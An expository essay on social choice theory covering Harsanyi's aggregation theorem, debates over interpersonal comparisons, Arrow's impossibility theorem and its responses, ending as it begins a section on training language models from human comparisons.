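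## Adding up people's utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and the dispute over utilitarianism

Robert can put a consistent price on a life and still not know how to weigh one patient's preferences against another's. Utilitarians think that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Jeremy Bentham, who made the doctrine famous, told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each person, but he didn't explain why they should add them rather than combine them in some other way. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation by deriving the sum from expected utility theory and the Pareto condition, neither of which involves adding one person's utility to another's.

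### From coin tosses to a sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So does the overall ranking, which orders the same lotteries by how good they are for everyone taken together. Finally, the Pareto condition holds for lotteries: if everyone finds two lotteries equally good, they are equally good overall, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better overall. From these premises it follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of

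W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the n people and a₁ to aₙ are positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that one can follow with two people and some fruit. In a simplified version, Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob nothing, and tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann nothing. Either way, each of them has a 1/2 chance of fruit, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the two lotteries are equally good overall. Let V be the utility function of the overall ranking, and set V at 0 when neither gets anything. Then

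1/2 × V(both get fruit) = 1/2 × V(only Ann does) + 1/2 × V(only Bob does),

so the value of giving fruit to both is the sum of the values of giving it to each alone.

The rest of the proof connects these values to Ann's and Bob's own utilities. If only Ann's outcome varies, Bob is indifferent, and by the Pareto condition the overall ranking must agree with Ann's about every lottery. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So V(only Ann does) is Ann's utility for an apple times some positive number, and that number is her weight. (This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on the assumption without stating it. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may then not be unique.)

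Under Harsanyi's theorem, how much a gain in Ann's utility counts cannot depend on how Bob is doing. This rules out ranking outcomes by the utility of whoever is worse off. Suppose fruit is worth 1 to each person and no fruit is worth 0. When Ann and Bob win or lose together, there is a 1/2 chance that the worse-off person has 1. When only one of them can win, the worse-off person is certain to have 0. Someone who ranks outcomes this way therefore prefers the first lottery, although neither Ann nor Bob does. Ranking outcomes by the product of their utilities fails for the same reason.

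*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when violations of the Pareto condition are small, the overall ranking is still close to a weighted sum. Economists have also extended the theorem to people with preferential gaps, such as Theresa, by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) derives rules for this case that respect some kinds of unanimity that earlier rules did not.

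Harsanyi had already published a different argument in 1953. In it, an observer has to choose between two societies, with an equal chance of being any member of the one she chooses and having that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she obeys expected utility theory, and if her preferences when she imagines being a particular member match that member's own, she will choose the society with the higher average utility. John Rawls later used a similar device but refused to give his observer any probabilities, and he concluded that she would protect the worst-off.

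Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, point to difficulties with Harsanyi's version. The observer brings her own attitude to risk, so different observers may disagree. If she has to set aside all her own preferences, it is unclear who is making the judgement. She must also compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, and the argument doesn't supply that comparison.

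### Where the weights come from

The aggregation theorem doesn't supply it either. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities under two policies are as follows.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Policy B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Policy A has the larger sum. But doubling all of Bob's numbers gives policy B the larger sum, even though the numbers still represent the same preferences. Keeping the original numbers and giving Bob twice Ann's weight has the same effect. Policy B has the larger weighted sum whenever Bob's weight is more than 1.5 times Ann's.

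No premise of the theorem can settle this, because every premise is about how one person, or the overall ranking, orders lotteries, and rewriting Bob's scale changes none of those orderings. Someone who already has a complete overall ranking can work out the weights from it. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, Ann's weight is the number w for which giving Ann her best outcome and Bob his worst is just as good as a lottery that gives both their best outcomes with probability w and both their worst outcomes otherwise. But someone who is wondering whether to favour Ann or Bob doesn't yet know w and is trying to find it out.

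Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to interpersonal comparisons. John Broome wrote that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought that one could derive them from it, given an overall ranking that one judged to be fair. Harsanyi compared them to subjective probabilities, saying that a rational person has to act as if she made such comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons. This seems right, since a large weight for Bob could mean either that one unit on his scale is a large amount of well-being or that he matters more than Ann, and the formula is the same in both cases.

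The comparison therefore has to come from somewhere else. One proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, much as the friends' score sheet did. This gives Ann's and Bob's worst outcomes the same score even if his is a dull afternoon and hers is torture. Another proposal adds a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference if Ann and Bob swap their levels of well-being. This yields equal weights, with the same utility function for both, but applying it requires already knowing when Ann and Bob are at the same level. Harsanyi at first accepted that each observer would have her own weights. He later chose scales that made the weights equal, a change Mongin and Pivato regret because none of his assumptions justifies it.

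### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but even with the weights agreed, Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how a person ranks lotteries. In the 1970s Sen objected that these may be different quantities. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann and Bob can have 5 units of well-being each, or Ann can have 10 and Bob none. Total well-being is 10 either way, but total utility is 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. An overall ranking that adds up these utilities meets all of Harsanyi's premises but prefers the equal division, so it isn't utilitarian. Philosophers call such a view *prioritarian*, because it gives more importance to a gain in well-being the worse off the recipient is.

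The economist John Weymark developed the objection. The man with the utility function √x is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The equation u(25) − u(0) = u(100) − u(25) only restates this indifference, so we can't infer from it that going from nothing to $25 benefits him as much as going from $25 to $100. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers attempts by Broome and Mathias Risse to justify that inference. He grants that one of them identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds in it no compelling normative reason to treat the numbers as more than an ordering.

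Harsanyi seems not to have understood the objection. He accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation", acting as a utilitarian while refusing the name. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that he had good reason to be puzzled. Before decision theory, she suggests, people could say that one life was better than another, but "well-being" had no determinate scale on which one improvement was exactly twice another. She compares this to movers asking whether a cubic box that is twice as big needs a door that is twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide. On her account, Harsanyi chose one of the scales that the word allowed and showed that, given his premises, weighted utilitarianism is true on that scale, and the rest of the dispute is about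 words. She concedes that equal weights don't follow from his premises.

We can test both positions on a case in which the choice of scale affects the decision. Suppose a hospital can give 10 extra years of life to one of two patients, or 4 extra years to each. Both patients would rather have 4 years for certain than a coin toss for 10 years or nothing, as they would if their utility were the square root of the number of years. A planner who measures well-being in years prefers a total of 10 to a total of 8, so he tosses a coin to decide who gets the 10 years. Each patient then faces the gamble that both consider worse than 4 years for certain.

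The planner's measure isn't absurd, and to that extent Sen is right that well-being and utility can differ. But the planner has to give up the Pareto condition for lotteries or say that the patients are wrong about which prospect is better for them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a utilitarian ranks certain outcomes by adding up some independent measure of well-being. If she can extend her ranking to lotteries without violating the axioms or the Pareto condition, then, under some technical assumptions, her measure must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for each person. This answers Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's theorem contained no "independent concept of individual utilities", at least for utilitarians who accept the axioms and the Pareto condition.

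Greaves replies that adding a symbol for well-being doesn't give the word a definite meaning. Her claim that only words are at stake is open to doubt, though. She accepts as a platitude that $100 does more for someone's well-being when he is on the breadline than when he is comfortably off. But a poor man who enjoys gambling may prefer a coin toss for $200 or nothing to a sure $100, and then his utility rises more with the second $100 than with the first. In his case, Harsanyi's scale conflicts with what people already believed about well-being. Greaves can answer that the gamble is bad for him, since she takes the rankings to be about what is good for a person, not what he prefers. But someone then has to judge which gambles are good for people, which is not a matter of words.

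Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by Harsanyi's theorem, how much inequality in well-being we should accept for a larger total depends on how much risk to well-being it is reasonable for one person to take. The overall ranking is utilitarian if it is best for each person to be neutral about such risks, and prioritarian if it is best to be cautious. If we also assume the principle of impartiality, the right attitude to risk must be the same for everyone, which they admit is hard to believe. People differ in how cautious they are, so we cannot find the right attitude just by looking at their choices.

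### Diamond's coin toss

Harsanyi called the assumptions of his aggregation theorem "almost trivial", but in 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that one of them is false. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a kidney and would benefit equally from the only one available. A doctor can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin. Total utility is 1 whoever gets the kidney, so the two procedures rank equally when utilities are added up. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

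Diamond rejected the independence axiom as applied to the overall ranking. If it is just as good for Bob to get the kidney as for Ann to get it, independence implies that any lottery between these outcomes is just as good as either. Diamond could accept the axiom for Ann's and Bob's own choices and still deny that it holds for the doctor's.

One of Harsanyi's answers was that people who judge on behalf of society must meet the ordinary standards of rationality. As Sen pointed out, this begs the question, since the example was meant to test whether those standards include independence. Harsanyi's other answer was that the coin toss comes after a "great lottery of life", which had already given each person an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. Mongin and Pivato note that one can resist this by applying different axioms to lotteries over who someone will be and to lotteries over what will happen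 to them. The answer also seems to justify too much. If the doctor gave Ann the kidney because they were old friends, it would not satisfy Bob to hear that he might have been born as the doctor's friend.

As with regret in Allais's example, a defender of the axiom could redescribe the outcomes and count "Bob dies without having had a chance" as worse than "Bob dies after losing a fair toss". This preserves independence, but it requires first judging that fair chances matter.

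Those who do think so must also decide whether to consider people's chances or how they end up. In an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob 1. Under another, a coin toss gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The toss gives them equal prospects, with an expected utility of 2 each, so an egalitarian who cares about chances will favour it. One who cares about how people end up will not, because the toss is certain to leave Ann and Bob further apart.

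### When people disagree about the probabilities

In all these examples, everyone accepts the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which people disagree about them. A robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each assign a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

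Both prefer this bet, so by the Pareto condition the robot should carry it out. But whatever the colour is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. A robot that adds up their utilities will split the cake, against the wishes of both. Critch and Russell show that choosing other fixed weights doesn't help, because none give both people an expected utility of 27.

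Philippe Mongin had proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. He used Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which people can assign different probabilities to the same events. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of options the same way, no overall ranking can satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto condition.

In the cake example, if Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the Pareto condition makes the overall value of a policy the sum of their expected utilities. Alice's utility then has a weight of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. But Savage's axioms require the overall ranking to value a division of the cake in the same way whatever the cake's colour, so the ratio of these weights has to stay the same. This is possible only if Alice and Bob share their probabilities, or if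 one of them has no weight, which the Pareto condition forbids.

Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because they disagree about the colour and about who should get the cake. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The overall ranking then adds up utilities and averages probabilities.

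Mongin and Pivato give a counterexample to this proposal. Suppose two people at first agree that three possibilities have probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One then learns that the third is false, and so becomes 96% sure of the first. The other learns that the first is false, and becomes 96% sure of the third. They therefore agree that an option that pays off in the first or third case is better than one that pays off only in the second. But if they combined what they know, they would see that the second is certain.

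*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) keeps the full Pareto condition but drops the fixed weights. Critch had in mind two countries that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal system must evaluate each party's interests using that party's beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system has since observed. With equal starting weights, observing a red cake gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. If the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the relative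 weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

So control shifts towards whoever predicted better. Critch derives this from the Pareto condition, without assuming that good forecasters deserve more influence. If control didn't shift, the parties would miss bets that both want to make. Whether that justifies the shift depends on whether such bets deserve respect. The argument is fairly convincing for two adults who, as the proof assumes, know each other's opinions and still disagree, but less so for two governments, because the people who lose the bet may never have shared their government's forecast.

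Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights, since a system that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal. Critch leaves the weights to bargaining and warns that the parties may have reasons to misstate their beliefs.

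## Arrow's theorem and the choice of which condition to drop

Harsanyi and Critch both add up utilities, so both need weights, and people's preferences alone don't supply them. Kenneth Arrow tried to do without weights. He thought it made no sense to compare the size of one person's utility with another's, so he let a group use only its members' rankings of the options. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he listed a few conditions that any acceptable aggregation rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all.

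### One set of ballots, three answers

Suppose 100 people rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Many elections use the plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins. Here A wins with 40. Other elections hold a runoff between the top two. C then drops out, its 25 supporters switch to B, and B beats A by 60 votes to 40. Yet C would beat either rival head to head, since 60 people prefer it to A and 65 prefer it to B. Head-to-head votes rank the options C, B, A, the reverse of their order by first places. The voters' preferences are the same throughout, so the choice of rule determines the winner. For this reason, Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats the choice of method as a value judgment in its own right.

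In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet recommended comparing options two at a time, which may seem the fairest method, but he also discovered that it can fail. Suppose the three friends planning a holiday are Ann, Bob and Cleo. From best to worst, Ann ranks the cities Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. Bob ranks them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam, and Cleo ranks them Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok. Two of the three prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The majority's preferences form a circle, even though each friend's own ranking is consistent.

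With only two options, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the formal theory gives a fairly clear answer. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Anyone who wants a different rule must reject at least one of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a jury that needs more than a bare majority to convict, a rule that justifiably treats "guilty" and "not guilty" differently.

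### Five conditions and a short proof

Arrow asked whether any rule could do for three or more options what majority rule does for two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people have.
- *Social ordering*: the answer is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
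- *The Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

The theorem is that when there are at least three options, no rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all five. (Authors who count four conditions, as Sen does, make social ordering part of the definition of a rule, which was also Arrow's practice.)

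Head-to-head majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. The plurality rule fails independence. For example, A leads B by 40 first places to 35 when C's 25 supporters rank the options C, B, A. If those supporters move C to last place, B leads A by 60 to 40, even though no voter has changed her ranking of A relative to B.

D'Antoni's proof in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (2024) is easy to follow in the three-person case. It assumes that no individual ranking has ties and that the group's ranking has none either. By independence, the group's ranking of two options then depends only on which one each person prefers.

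Under Arrow's conditions, a person who can decide one pair of cities against everyone else can decide every pair. Suppose a group of three ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok whenever Ann alone prefers it. Let Ann rank the cities Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff, and let the other two rank them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam. The group ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok because Ann does, and Bangkok above Cardiff because everyone does. By transitivity, it must rank Amsterdam above Cardiff, although only Ann prefers it. So Ann also decides that pair alone, and similar steps show that she decides the others.

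A rule for the three friends therefore depends only on whether Ann, Bob and Cleo would each prevail when alone against the other two. Those three yes-or-no answers allow eight rules, out of more than 10¹⁶⁸ that would be possible without independence and the Pareto condition.

If nobody prevails alone, the rule is majority voting, which produced the circle above. If each of the three prevails alone, the minority always wins, and the same rankings produce a circle in the opposite direction. If only Bob and Cleo each prevail alone, the group goes against Ann whenever the three aren't unanimous. For example, Ann might rank the cities Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, while Bob ranks them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam, and Cleo ranks them Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok. The group must then go against Ann by putting Amsterdam above Bangkok and Bangkok above Cardiff. But all three prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam,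 so the group must too, which completes a circle. The same happens if any other two people each prevail alone. That leaves only rules under which exactly one person prevails alone, and that person is a dictator.

D'Antoni shows how to find such a set of rankings for every non-dictatorial rule and any larger group. Bonifacio, who gives another new proof in *Dictatorial profiles* (2026), attributes the theorem's force to how reasonable the conflicting conditions are. But Arrow wrote that his conditions were "of course value judgments and could be called into question". The proof shows that at least one of them must be dropped, and dropping any of them has drawbacks.

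### Limiting what people may prefer

Suppose the 100 voters see A as the left-wing option, B as the right-wing one and C as lying in between, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences *single-peaked*. He proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, head-to-head votes never form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. If the 100 voters line up from left to right, the 50th and 51st both favour C, so C wins. (An even number of voters can produce troublesome ties, but adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking solves this.) The three friends' preferences can't be single-peaked, because the middle option would then be nobody's last choice, and each city is somebody's last choice.

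Arrow took this way out in 1950. He wanted to keep the ban on interpersonal comparisons and the demand for a consistent ranking, so he concluded that people's values would have to be sufficiently alike. Self-interest doesn't make them so. If two people share ten units each of two goods, the first person might get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. None of these three divisions gives either person more of both goods than another does. Even if both care only about their own share, each could rank the divisions in any order, so the theorem applies.

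Some political theorists hope that discussion, unlike self-interest, can get people to see an issue along the same line, even when they disagree about which point on it is best. Experiments that recorded people's rankings before and after group discussion are consistent with this, but whether it happens depends on the people and the issue. A rule that works only for single-peaked preferences can't pick a city for Ann, Bob and Cleo, so somebody would still have to choose one.

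Restricting the domain can also change what the other conditions mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he and his neighbour always win. Zelig therefore meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, even though he only copies his neighbour's opinions.

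### Settling for less than a ranking

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group isn't a person, so there is no reason to expect its preferences to be transitive just because a rational person's are. Arrow answered that without transitivity, a group's choice depends on the order in which it compares the options. The three friends' votes show how. If they vote on Amsterdam and Bangkok first, Amsterdam wins and then loses to Cardiff. If they start with Bangkok and Cardiff, Bangkok wins and then loses to Amsterdam. Whichever city they leave until last wins, so the person who sets the order of the votes can decide where they go.

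A group can avoid this without a full ranking if its strict preferences are transitive, even if its ties are not. For example, it might count A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while preferring A to C. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed relaxing Arrow's condition in this way, and the other four conditions can then hold together.

However, Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper whose main result dates from 1969, proves that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a fixed set of people who decide any question on which they agree and produce a tie whenever they disagree. If the oligarchy has one member, he is a dictator. If everyone belongs to it, each person has a veto, and the 100 voters tie all three options because they disagree about every pair. Gibbard called this dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's". The same difficulty affects a group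 that leaves options unranked whenever its members disagree. Its preferences are consistent, but it has no ranking in the cases for which it needed a rule.

### Overruling a unanimous group

Arrow thought the Pareto condition was "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Dropping it does little to escape his theorem. A group could then fix its ranking in advance and ignore everyone's preferences, or always do the opposite of what one chosen person wants, and few people defend either rule. But in 1970 Sen gave an independent reason to doubt the condition.

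In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Lewd and Prude, who could read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, to broaden Prude's mind. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

Sen assumed that each man should have the final say on at least one purely personal matter. Lewd should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so it is better that he reads it. Prude should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so it is better that nobody does. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition that is better too. The three judgements form a circle. The argument doesn't use independence, and knowing how strongly the two men feel would not resolve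 the conflict.

One response is to disregard preferences about other people's private lives. But Arrow had already noted that a formal ranking doesn't distinguish a man's dislike of factory smoke over his garden from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, and that deciding which of them should count is itself a value judgement. Other critics say that Sen misdescribed rights. On their view, a right to read a book is the freedom to read it, and implies nothing about how to rank states of society. If Lewd and Prude simply use this freedom, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, so they might strike a bargain. That suggests Sen's objection is stronger against a planner who would impose the unanimous preference on them than against letting them act on it.

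Even so, the example casts doubt on the Pareto condition, the best candidate for a premise that nearly everyone accepts. Most people who accept it are probably thinking of cases like the friends' holiday, where nobody has a preference about what others should be allowed to read.

### Dropping independence

Most of the criticism falls on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which would probably draw more if its name didn't include the word "irrelevant". Arrow defended the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have filled in their ballots. He thought officials should cross out the name and count again, so that opinions about the dead candidate make no difference. But the voters in his example keep the same rankings, and independence also restricts what can happen when rankings change. If voters change only where they place C, the group's ranking of A and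 B must stay the same, even if C is still a candidate. The economist Ian Little saw no reason to accept this constraint, writing in 1952 that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order".

Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, accuses defenders of the independence condition of using "irrelevant" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the US presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The condition also treats their opinions of Ralph Nader as irrelevant to that choice, although he was on the ballot.

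Arrow's defence of independence is also in tension with his requirement that a group have a single ranking, which doesn't depend on what is available, and choose the highest available option on it. If only the available options matter, it is hard to see why there should be such a ranking. Gibbard argued in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014) that the case for independence undermines this requirement.

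A group that drops independence can use positional rules (the Borda rule is the best known), which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. It can also consider some kinds of fairness. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either would prefer the other's basket. This test requires knowing how they rank the present division against one with the baskets swapped, even if nobody is proposing a swap. A group that uses this information to choose between the present division and some third one violates independence.

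Arrow had the opposite reaction to a similar case, in which a community divides its bread and wine in a way everyone thinks fair, with more wine and less bread for the wine-lovers, and then all the wine is destroyed. He felt that the wine-lovers had no claim to extra bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect the division of what remains. He called independence, understood in this way, "a valid value judgment, to me at least". Anyone who agrees with him about the wine and with Fleurbaey about the fruit must reject independence as a general rule.

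A better argument for the condition is that voters can exploit rules that violate it. In the runoff among the 100 voters, B wins, which is the worst result for A's 40 supporters. If 11 of them vote for C in the first round, A comes last with 29 votes, against 35 for B and 36 for C. C then beats B in the runoff by 65 to 35, so the 11 gain by misreporting their first choice. But Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners, and lets people rank the options freely must either have a dictator or sometimes reward a false ballot.

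One can also weaken independence instead of dropping it. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls Arrow's version unjustifiably strong and proposes a weaker one, in which the group's choice between two options may depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, as well as on which she prefers. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with May's conditions and a weak requirement of consistency. It treats the number of options between A and B as a sign of how much a voter prefers A to B, which is a rough guide at best, since anyone can change that number by adding options.

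### Telling the rule more than a ranking

All these responses to the theorem keep Arrow's assumption that rankings are the only information a group may use. Arrow knew how much depended on this assumption, and restated his theorem as a claim about what is possible "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider allowing such comparisons the most promising way to avoid the theorem.

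Sen worked out how to do so in 1970. He replaced each person's ranking with numbers for her welfare and asked which features of those numbers were meaningful. The two policies from the discussion of Harsanyi's weights can illustrate this too.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Policy B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The sum favours policy A, as before. The *maximin* rule, which Rawls recommended, protects whoever is worst off, and it favours policy B.

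Suppose we can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. Then we could just as well write 7 in place of Ann's 10, because it would still be the highest of the four numbers. The sum would now be higher under policy B, by 10 to 9, so which policy has the higher sum depends on something we don't know. Maximin still picks policy B. Suppose instead that we can compare Ann's gains and losses with Bob's but not their levels of welfare. Then we could add 5 to both of Bob's numbers without losing any information. The sum is still higher under policy A, by 17 to 15. But the worse-off person now has 7 under policy A and 4 under policy B, so maximin picks policy A instead of policy B.

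Comparing people's welfare levels therefore allows us to use maximin, and comparing their gains allows us to use sums. Either kind of comparison is enough for a rule to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare numbers. If both comparisons make sense, we still have to choose between the two rules.

Sen also proved that better measurement of each person separately doesn't help. Even if everyone has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, the impossibility remains until we can compare one person's scale with another's. (Harsanyi's sum is no exception. His theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, while independence restricts how the group's ranking may respond when preferences change.)

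This approach therefore requires comparing different people's welfare, which Arrow wanted to avoid, and the comparison is partly a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. If welfare means getting what one wants, the first is as well off on a cheap diet as the second is on caviar. Many people would hesitate to divide a food budget on that basis. Measuring welfare by resources avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which resources matter.

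If every voter grades each option on a scale from "excellent" to "terrible", the group can rank the options by their median grades. A person's grades for A and B needn't change when she reconsiders C, so this method satisfies a version of independence along with Arrow's other conditions. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. Grading therefore also requires comparisons between people, though weaker ones than adding up their welfare does.

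### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that if the same ballots can elect A, B or C, the result reflects the voting rule and the skill of whoever controls the agenda, and there is no popular will for an election to reveal. He thought voting could still remove bad officials. According to Mackie, the view that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible" became the main trend in American political science.

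Mackie's reply is mostly empirical. He argues that circular majorities, agenda control and strategic voting do too little harm, happen too rarely and are too easy to remedy to undermine democracy. He re-examines every serious historical example, including Riker's account of the origins of the US Civil War. There are also theoretical reasons to think he may be right about frequency. If every ranking were equally likely, circular majorities would become more common as the number of voters grew, but even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer, and real voters' rankings are hardly random.

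*Can Populism Be Defended*, a review article on the debate, finds Mackie's case against Riker's empirical claims powerful but his theoretical argument against Riker less convincing. The example of the 100 voters shows a gap in the theoretical argument. Their preferences contain no cycle, but plurality, runoffs and head-to-head votes still produce different winners. Mackie can say that C is the people's choice because it beats every rival head to head. That standard is plausible, but choosing it is a further judgement about what the popular will is, and a supporter of A could reply that 40 people put A first and only 25 put C first.

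Riker's inference also has a gap, because it assumes that a popular will would have to meet all five of the conditions that no rule can jointly meet. Mackie points out that the axioms of social choice theory, unlike those of geometry, are controversial. Lehtinen likewise argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that the theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy in general if one of the conditions is unacceptable as a norm. The case of Nader makes it difficult to believe that an election reveals nothing unless it satisfies independence.

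Sen and others read the theorem as showing that rankings contain too little information. This seems right for a government comparing tax policies, since it can look at incomes, health and much else besides what people prefer. This reading is less helpful for elections, because officials counting ballots usually have only rankings, and many voters would have a reason to exaggerate if asked how strongly they felt.

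### Whether the new argument is easier

Since Arrow's theorem, anyone who wants a fair way to combine preferences has to argue about which of his conditions to drop, whereas before they could hope to keep them all. That argument is in some respects easier, because almost nobody defends oligarchies or rankings fixed in advance, which leaves few conditions as serious candidates. People have also changed their minds about these conditions for reasons. Arrow's late remark about grades is one example. In Sen's terms, it suggests that Arrow's restriction to rankings was a non-basic judgement, which he was willing to reconsider when he saw what else voters could report.

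The timing of the choice also matters. Arrow posed the problem as choosing a rule before anyone knows what people will prefer. At that stage a voter can't tell which rule will favour her, so she has to judge each one on its merits. Once the ballots are in, A's 40 supporters have a reason to prefer the plurality rule and B's 35 supporters have a reason to prefer a runoff, so their argument about conditions repeats their argument about A and B in more technical language.

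The change of subject helps less with questions about who should get what. A government choosing between the two policies in the table needs to know whether Ann's gain under policy A matters more than Bob's loss. Sen's framework shows which comparison each rule requires, which makes the disagreement more precise. But Ann and Bob were already disagreeing about that comparison, and Arrow had hoped to find a rule that didn't need it.

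## Training language models on human comparisons: a voting rule nobody chose

Companies that build chatbots also combine people's preferences, although the procedure looks more like statistics than a vote. A language model trained only to continue internet text gives many useless or dangerous answers. Nobody has written down a complete definition of a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers ask people called annotators to compare answers. They use the results to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

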